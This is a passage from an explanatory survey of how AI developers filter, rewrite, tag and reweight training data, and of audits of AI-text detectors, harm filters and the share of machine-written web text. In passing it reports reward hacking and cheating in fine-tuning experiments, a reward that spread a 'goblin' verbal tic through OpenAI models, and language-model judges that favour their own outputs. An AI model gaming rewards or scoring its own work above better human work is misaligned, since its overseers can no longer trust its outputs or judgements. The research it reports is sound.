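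An instruction can serve as a tag during fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. The training prompt asks for a mean or harassing reply. The aim is for the model to learn to be persuasive without being toxic when it isn't asked to be. The exact wording matters, since asking for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" did not work. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's coding experiment fits this idea, because training made cheating less common when they kept the prompt that had invited it.

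### Rewriting it

Rewriting keeps the information in a flagged text but removes the harmful wording. Earlier methods needed models trained on toxic text, but *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a general language model can do the rewriting if it is capable enough.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined rewriting with tags to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored the harmfulness of web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote moderately harmful text to explain its context and risks, for example by turning a web page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation between a parent and child. It turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

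After pretraining, every version of the model learned to refuse harmful requests and then received some further training on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten text | 33.6% |
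| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding ethics articles | 20.0% |
| Adding tags | about 8% |

The researchers inserted the tags at random places in unsafe text. During generation, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to a tag. When the researchers introduced tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that the effects of changing pretraining data lasted through later fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

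Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on safe text did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns. The table is weak evidence for this, because that model was also trained on less data and the experiment had no control in which the same amount of text was removed at random. The later rows don't settle the question either, since training on refusals teaches the behaviour that the test measures.

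*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes such a control, and its results favour removal. About 3.4% of the sentences in its small training corpus were toxic. Dropping them all significantly reduced the model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. Rewriting the toxic sentences with Llama-3.3-70B slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten sentences carried Llama's biases, much as the paraphrases in Gisler's study carried a teacher's preference.

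A false positive does less harm when flagged text is rewritten rather than filtered out. A filter removes a harmless history lesson completely, while rewriting leaves a version of it in the corpus. Maini and colleagues could therefore use an aggressive detector, which took the higher of two classifiers' scores for each text. Tagging is more sensitive to false positives. If the detector often tags harmless discussions of medicine, for instance, the search procedure will steer the model away from that subject.

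### The case for keeping bad data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues argue that some toxic text should stay in the corpus unlabeled. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

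One method was activation steering, which uses a probe to find a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. The researchers shifted the model's activations away from that direction as the model wrote. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from the ToxiGen test.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
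| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but made every treatment work better. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its ability to predict ordinary text was damaged less. The benefit of steering was largest at about 10% 4chan text and declined beyond that.

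Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts than dimensions in its activations, so rare concepts have to share directions with unrelated ones. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, informal speech, steering away from toxicity also suppresses informal speech. A model that sees more toxic text develops a more separate direction for toxicity. In support of this explanation, probes detected toxic text more accurately in a model that had trained on 4chan.

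The 4chan models trained on more text in total, which might account for part of the improvement. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text to the clean model's training data would have tested this. The evidence on resistance to attacks is also weak. With strong steering, attacks designed to produce harmful output succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance. The method also depends on the steering staying in place, so someone who removes it from an open model is left with the more toxic version.

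Later work suggests the argument applies to some kinds of bad data and not others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text about biological threats and found that the resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to retrain. The paper suggests that a model may need to see examples of a bad tendency, such as toxicity, to learn to avoid it. Dangerous knowledge is different because a model can't use precise facts it never learned.

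Rathi and Radford (2026) support this distinction in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with about a 30-fold cut for removing whole documents. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so a model doesn't always need to know a subject to recognise it.

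Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make a broader case against quality filters in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They compared a 670-million-token sample of the Common Crawl web archive with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text, given enough passes through it. Large models even tolerated documents made of random letters and benefited from documents with shuffled words.

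For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that dropping the filter would start to improve results at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training. That is roughly 700 times what a trillion-parameter model would need for one pass through the archive, so most developers still have good reason to filter. The archive also dates from before 2023, when the web contained little text from modern chatbots. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text that looks like high-quality text could be harmful, and a chatbot's fluent mistakes fit that description.

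### Training the next detector on flagged conversations

Flagged conversations are also useful for training better detectors. The version of Anthropic's consumer privacy policy that took effect in September 2025 allows the company to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, even when the user has opted out of model training. A developer that deleted these conversations would lose its best examples of real misuse. Because a classifier produces a score instead of text, leakage is a smaller concern here, as long as the same conversations stay out of the chatbot's training data.

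The main danger is that one detector's decisions determine what the next detector can learn. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations contain harmful requests, 100 in plain language and 100 in coded slang. The first detector flags 90 of the plain requests, 30 of the coded ones and 80 harmless conversations. People review only these 200 flagged conversations and correctly label 120 as harmful. The developer treats everything else as harmless and trains a new detector on all 10,000 conversations.

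In the new training data, 90% of the plain requests are labeled "harmful", but only 30% of the coded ones are, because nobody reviewed the other 70. If the new detector flags every conversation it rates as more than 50% likely to be harmful, it will flag all the plain requests and none of the coded ones. If it also flags only 10 harmless conversations, reviewers would see a great improvement, because the share of flagged conversations that are harmful rises from 60% to 91%. But the detector now catches only 100 of the 200 harmful requests, down from 120, and no coded request will reach a reviewer again.

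Leaving the unreviewed conversations out of training would help in this case, because all 30 coded requests in the data would then have the right label and the new detector would probably catch more such requests. But this works only for kinds of misuse that the first detector sometimes caught. If it had missed all the coded requests, the new detector would have no labeled examples of them to learn from. The type of detector may matter too. Rathi and Radford found that classifiers that label single tokens could improve on the weak labels they learned from, while classifiers that label whole documents could not.

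A more reliable remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged conversations. After the first round, 80 of the 9,800 unflagged conversations are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about eight harmful ones, seven of them in code. Each sampled conversation represents 9.8 unflagged ones, so the developer can estimate that the detector missed about 80 harmful conversations and can give each sampled one 9.8 times the weight in training. But people have to read five times as many conversations as the detector flagged, and nearly all of the sampled ones are private and harmless.

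## Audits: whose text detectors and filters remove

In the thousand-document example, the origin detector wrongly flagged one group's documents ten times as often as another's. Audits of real detectors have found both larger and smaller gaps, depending on the detector, the threshold and the kind of writing.

### Essays by non-native speakers

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

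The two sets of essays differed in the writers' ages and the tasks as well as in first language. But a second test suggests that vocabulary mattered a great deal. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the share flagged fell to 12%. When they had it simplify the words in the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Because ChatGPT had edited both sets, the essays that the detectors passed in this test were partly machine-written.

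Most of those detectors relied on GPT-2 and are long out of date. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin later reported that false positives from its own detector, which it sells to schools, differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on documents by non-native speakers, mostly academic papers and application essays, before and after a native speaker edited them. About 105,000 of the documents date from 2018 to 2022, so the researchers could treat any flag on them as a false positive. Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers, supplied the documents, and South Korean state grants supported the research. The table gives false-positive rates for eight of the detectors.

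| Detector | Original documents | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DivEye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The extreme rates mean little because the researchers converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them, whereas a developer would set a threshold for each. They also tested no machine text, so a detector with a rate near zero might be excellent at telling human text from machine text or might flag almost nothing. They included no native writers for comparison, so the study can't show whether the gap that Liang and colleagues found has closed.

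The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and the content stay the same. Editing cut MAGE's false positives by more than half but raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter. Filtering with MAGE would therefore remove more writing by people who hadn't paid for an editor, while filtering with Fast-DetectGPT would remove more by people who had. MAGE is particularly relevant here because Drayson and colleagues trained their detector on the text collection of the same name.

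*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), which introduced DivEye, shows how much detectors' results depend on the set-up. The researchers trained or configured three detectors on a mixture of machine text and English essays by German and Spanish speakers, then tested them on more essays from the same collection. DivEye was right 82% of the time, Fast-DetectGPT 72% and Binoculars 68%. Binoculars flagged almost none of Park's documents but did badly on non-native writing in this test. DivEye's developers ran the comparison, so its lead deserves some caution.

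### Formal writing by native speakers

More recent evidence suggests that writers of the most polished prose may be most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested a detector built on the language model ELECTRA. At its default threshold, it wrongly flagged 34% of *New York Times* articles and 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students. The public detector chatgpt-detector-roberta also flagged 56% of the formal essays, at a threshold meant to produce 1% false alarms.

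The rate depends heavily on the threshold:

- When the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary human text, the ELECTRA detector flagged 40% of the formal essays.
- When the threshold caught 90% of machine text of a familiar kind, it flagged 5.5% of them.
- To catch 90% of the text from generators it had never seen, it had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections.

A web crawl contains text from many generators that a detector has never seen, so the last figure is probably the most relevant to a developer. Even the first figure implies a noticeable change to a corpus. If formal essays made up 10% of the human writing and the rest was ordinary text, filtering would reduce the essays' share to 6.3%.

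Smirnov found much less of a problem with non-standard English. With the threshold set to catch 90% of familiar machine text, the false-positive rate was near zero for exam essays by learners of English, African American speech and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. This is the best evidence that the false-positive gap for non-native writers can close, though it doesn't show that it has closed in every detector. The bias against formal writing also appeared in Chinese and in Python code.

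Smirnov's explanation is that detectors mostly measure how predictable a text is. An ideal detector would divide the probability that a machine would write the text by the probability that a person would. Suppose a machine would write a formal sentence with a probability of 8 in a million and a person would with a probability of 4 in a million, while for a slangy sentence the probabilities are 2 and 1 in a million. Both ratios are 2, so the sentences are equally good evidence of a machine. But a detector that uses only the machine's probability scores the formal sentence four times as high. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly correct for this, and neither was more likely to flag formal human writing than informal writing.

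Predictability also helps reconcile Smirnov's results with Liang's. Learners' mistakes make their writing less predictable, but a small vocabulary makes it more predictable. Smirnov found that correcting the grammar in learners' essays raised the estimated probability that a machine wrote them by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the rise for fluent native writing. Liang and colleagues changed the vocabulary instead, which lowered the scores.

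Some of the measured differences between groups may therefore be differences between kinds of writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian text, makes this argument, noting that anyone can write in a formal register or follow a rigid template. If most of a group's writing in the data is exam essays, the group could look disadvantaged because of the genre. The filter would still remove its writing, but the developer would need to correct for genre rather than nationality.

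The same paper cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas of four detectors on nearly 2,000 passages from six everyday genres. The open detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. When the auditors allowed at most 0.5% false positives, only one commercial detector could still detect machine text.

Smirnov tried six kinds of technical fix, and none removed the bias against formal writing while keeping the detector able to recognise new generators. Calibrating on formal essays reduced their false-positive rate from 68% to 42%, but aggressive calibration raised another group's rate to as much as 80%. The only solution Smirnov found was to train on labelled examples of formal human writing, which requires labels for every affected group. This may be easier for an AI developer than for a school, because web pages saved before late 2022 provide plenty of formal writing that is almost certainly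 human.

### Quality and harm filters

Developers filtered web text for quality and offensive content long before chatbots became common. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the word list used to clean C4, a popular web corpus, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested a quality filter like the one used for GPT-3 on American school newspapers. The filter favoured newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

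*AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) examined who had written the filtered text, using the pages where website owners describe themselves. Some quality classifiers favoured websites about certain subjects, much as a topic filter would. Tools meant to select English missed some English text from particular parts of the world. Both kinds of filter can remove one group's work more often than another's without detecting anything about the writers' identities.

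In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted the people mentioned in texts rather than the people who wrote them. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl, matched the names in them to Wikidata, and applied seven filters. The table shows the share of mentions that six of these filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

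| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
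| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect on the corpus is small. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the C4 word list, the harshest of the harm filters. The Reddit-based quality filter has a much larger effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share to 24.7%.

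Losses were larger than these averages in some contexts. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, although it wasn't among the five most common occupations for Western women overall. A developer may well want to remove most of that text. The choice of filter also matters, because another toxicity classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

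The Reddit-based quality filter kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences, so a quality filter cannot replace a harm filter. The study relies on Wikidata, which mostly covers well-known people, and it provides no information about dialects or about how often the filters remove writing by ordinary people.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

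A verifier that is itself a language model can favour machine text over human text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use the term self-preference for a model's tendency to score its own outputs above others that people consider equally good.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own output most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own.

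*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more consistent bias in medical question answering. It compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer, so that a judge wouldn't be counted as biased just for ranking its own good answer highly. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did, and favoured answers from related models about as strongly. Seven of the eight judges still showed the bias when the scoring criteria were removed. Hiding the models' names is unlikely to help either, because revealing them slightly reduced the bias.

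Models may prefer their own work even when a person's is better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports an earlier round of tests, describes the standard as a rubric that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. In that round, the best models met 65% of the rubric, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work.

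A quality filter often has to choose between human and machine text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested a similar choice by having models compare résumés they had written with human-written ones. Most of the larger models strongly preferred their own. The size of this preference may differ in data filtering, which is a different task.

A judge with even a moderate preference for machine text would reduce the human share of the data it filters. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 human answers and 1,000 machine answers of equal quality, and the judge keeps 400 of the human ones and 600 of the machine ones. The human share falls from 50% to 40%. Adding an origin detector would shift the mix back toward human answers, but it wouldn't necessarily undo the damage, because it would probably also remove some of the formal human answers that the judge had kept.

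### DALL·E 2: from a filter to a model

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), which describes how the company prepared an image generator's training data, shows how a filter's bias carried over into a model. OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images and removed everything they flagged. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break the company's rules.

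To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

The captions showed a similar change. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests two causes: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated both possibilities.

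OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training:

1. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. It trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset.
3. It divided this probability by the probability that the image came from the filtered dataset. An image with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore had a weight of 4.
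4. It multiplied each image's contribution to the training loss by its weight, which has much the same effect as repeating the image that many times.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining images show cats. A dog picture has a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, because dogs make up half of that dataset and a third of the filtered one. Its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. By the same calculation, a cat picture has a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the equal split.

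In terms of the reweighting formula, each item gets a weight of Z/k(x), which cancels out its keep rate.

Reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every image that passes a fixed threshold has the same keep rate, so a classifier that learned the filter's exact rule would give all the remaining images the same weight, and reweighting would change nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories, such as pictures of women, but couldn't tell exactly which pictures the filter would remove. OpenAI then gave more weight to the categories that had lost the most.

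When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had found bias. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and it gives no counts of the men and women in the generated images.

Reweighting can't bring back anything the filter removed completely, such as every picture of women at the beach. The method also aims to reproduce the unfiltered dataset, which would be a mistake with an origin detector. The unfiltered crawl contains the machine text the developer wanted to remove, so the weights would favour text that resembles machine text.

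A developer could run the origin detector on web pages from before late 2022 and measure what share of each kind of human writing it keeps. If it kept 60% of formal essays, each surviving essay would get a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This would correct the proportions within the human writing, but any machine-written essays that passed would get the extra weight too.

### The missing links for text

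For text, the audits cover only parts of the process from detector to corpus to model. The tests of origin detectors measured errors on essays, manuscripts and news articles, but not how filtering would change the mix of writers in a web crawl. That change also depends on how much each group contributes to the crawl, and web pages rarely record who wrote them. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured changes in a web corpus but left the effect on trained models to future work. The tests of model judges show which answers the judges rate higher, not what a corpus selected by them would contain.

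None of these text audits trained a language model on the filtered data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* trained small models after removing toxic sentences, and the models showed less social bias. But a model can express less prejudice while getting worse at understanding a dialect, so this result doesn't show whether a group's writing is still well represented.

A filter's effect on a corpus may not be enough to predict its effect on a model. In OpenAI's data, filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" relative to "man" by only about 9%, yet the model trained on the filtered data generated chief executives who were almost all men. The filter may have removed more women from business settings than the overall figure suggests, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

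A test for text could copy OpenAI's design. A developer would train two otherwise identical language models, one on the full data and one on data filtered by an origin detector, then compare how well each predicts new writing by different groups. Because filtering also shrinks the dataset, the developer should train a third model on a corpus cut to the same size by removing documents at random. If the filtered model did worse than this third model on formal prose or a regional dialect, the cause would be which documents the detector removed, and the developer could then test whether reweighting the data fixed the problem.

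## Reports from developers and measurements of the web

Experiments show what can happen when a model's outputs end up in training data, but evidence that it happens in commercial products comes mostly from developers' accounts. The most detailed account is *Where the goblins came from*, in which OpenAI explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

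In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common and OpenAI noticed a pattern. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

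The system prompt for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the rollouts with either word higher.

OpenAI gave this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as training continued, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the tic more common in rollouts, some rollouts become fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics.

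OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's use of creature words fell. The company also removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was found. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for removing it.

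### What the case leaves open

The parallel rise in mentions is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but weaker evidence for the loop, because a habit can also spread within a single round of training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested for this kind of spread after reading about the OpenAI case. They fine-tuned copies of two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy. They measured how often each copy mentioned goblins under the other prompts.

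The habit spread widely in the copy trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but in some other copies it appeared mostly under the training prompt. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, a habit tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. Distance from the default state correlated with how narrowly a habit was confined to its training prompt, at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Habits learned under other prompts also spread further if the model had first been fine-tuned without a system prompt. All of this happened without the trained model's own rollouts being reused as training data.

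To show that reused rollouts contributed, OpenAI would have to compare a model fine-tuned with the creature examples to one fine-tuned without them, and its account includes no such comparison. GPT-5.5's behavior isn't enough to show this either, because the model may have learned the habit from the faulty reward, from the fine-tuning data or from both. The habit could have passed from the older model through synthetic data, since OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 among the models that generated it.

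Filtering by word can also remove harmless examples. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in the fine-tuning data were legitimate, so a filter for that word would mostly have removed good examples, such as answers about biology. "Pigeon" and "troll" also have ordinary uses. OpenAI doesn't report how many examples the filter removed or how many of those were harmless.

A word filter also misses any part of a habit that isn't on its list. The reward may have favoured other kinds of whimsy, and OpenAI found the raccoons only after it started looking for goblins. Subliminal learning is another possibility, though probably a minor one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and transfer is usually weak between models with different starting weights. It could matter if a late checkpoint of GPT-5.5 produced rollouts for training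 one of its earlier checkpoints.

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published figures on how often models trained after the fix mention creatures. Even a large drop wouldn't show that the filter worked, because OpenAI removed the reward and retired the personality at about the same time. Zhao and Wu's team tested a way to contain a habit without filtering the data, by penalising changes in the model's behaviour under a reference prompt. In their reinforcement learning experiment, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model still became more accurate.

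### What developers disclose about filtering

OpenAI's summary of GPT-5.5's training data follows a form that the EU's AI Act requires. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including pages from Common Crawl and from OpenAI's own crawler, which collected pages until December 2025. It also lists conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. Machine-written text could therefore have reached GPT-5.5 through the web, deliberate generation, reused rollouts and conversation logs.

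According to the summary, OpenAI filtered this data for quality and safety, removed duplicates, and tried to exclude personal information, illegal content and websites known for copyright infringement. The summary doesn't mention removing machine-written text, but that is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't remove it, because the form has no question about it. The form's section on synthetic data covers only what a developer generates or commissions, not chatbot text that a crawler picks up by accident.

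The clearest example of a developer filtering by origin is from 2022, when OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on audio from the web with matching transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from older speech recognisers, so OpenAI wrote rules to find and remove them. For example, a transcript entirely in capitals or without a single comma was unlikely to be a person's work. The rules could be simple because the older systems left obvious traces, whereas current chatbots punctuate well.

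Developers have written much more about quality. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta found that training its largest model on that model's own coding answers didn't help and could make it worse, although smaller models improved when trained on the larger one's answers. To solve this, Meta ran the generated code and used the results as a check. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their matrix experiment.

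Developers also use models to choose which human writing to keep. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token corpus drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and a smaller version called FineWeb-Edu. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Llama 3 score 500,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier on most of those scores, and dropped every page the classifier scored below 3. This removed 92% of the corpus. Models trained on the remaining pages did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but a stricter threshold significantly lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense. Since some language models prefer machine-written answers, a classifier trained on a model's scores might also favour machine-written pages. The paper reports no test of this.

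Such heavy filtering creates a shortage of training data, which developers fill with machine-generated text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), who built the Nemotron-CC corpus at Nvidia, point out that the filtering behind corpora like FineWeb-Edu discards about 90% of the data and leaves too little for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several quality classifiers, relied less on hand-written rules, and had a language model rephrase web text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens from the best part of their corpus scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, than one trained on a leading rival corpus. Arcee took the same approach much further with its Trinity models, and neither developer treats machine origin as a reason to reject a text.

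A quality filter can't replace an origin detector when machine text looks good enough to pass, and sometimes even nonsense passes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps them in a maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 36 pages of one such maze in two of its 2025 crawls, and one of those pages ended up in FineWeb. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with a confidence score of 98.5%. One page among 443 million documents does no harm, and the other 35 were kept out. But nonsense should be the easiest kind of machine text to remove, and a fluent chatbot answer has a much better chance of passing.

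### How much of the web machines have written

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a free AI-text detector, and counted a page as AI-written or substantially AI-edited if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages reached that score.

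This share covers everything still online, including pages from long before chatbots. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% reached the threshold. According to the team's methodology, published by Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and they aren't a random selection, so the 35% may not hold for all new pages. For example, news sites and blogs may well date their pages more often than shops do.

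Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, report much higher figures using the same detector. They analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for the detector's errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

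| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two studies rank the domains in the same order and both show an upward trend, but their estimates of the level differ by a factor of three or more. That difference matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to filter.

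### Correcting for a detector's errors

Some of the disagreement comes from the detector's mistakes. Suppose machines wrote a share p of the pages. The detector catches a fraction s of those, called its sensitivity, and has a false-positive rate of f. The share of pages it flags is then F = ps + (1 − p)f, and rearranging gives

p = (F − f)/(s − f)

In Pew's July sample, F is 10%. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, almost all of them presumably by mistake, so f is about 1%. Pew doesn't report the sensitivity, but Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully machine-written English texts. With these numbers, p is 0.09/0.71, or about 13%.

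The calculation is only illustrative because the two teams used different thresholds. Visokay's flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and Pew's flagged 1%, so Pew's is probably stricter and catches less machine text. If Pew's threshold caught half of machine text, the corrected share would be 18%. The share would be 32.8% if it caught 28%.

The two studies analyzed different text, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and excluded pages where it was under 500 characters. Pew used Common Crawl's text files, which Hugging Face suspects contain too much menu text and boilerplate. If a chatbot wrote a page's article but the menus around it are ten years old, the menus may lower the page's score below the threshold.

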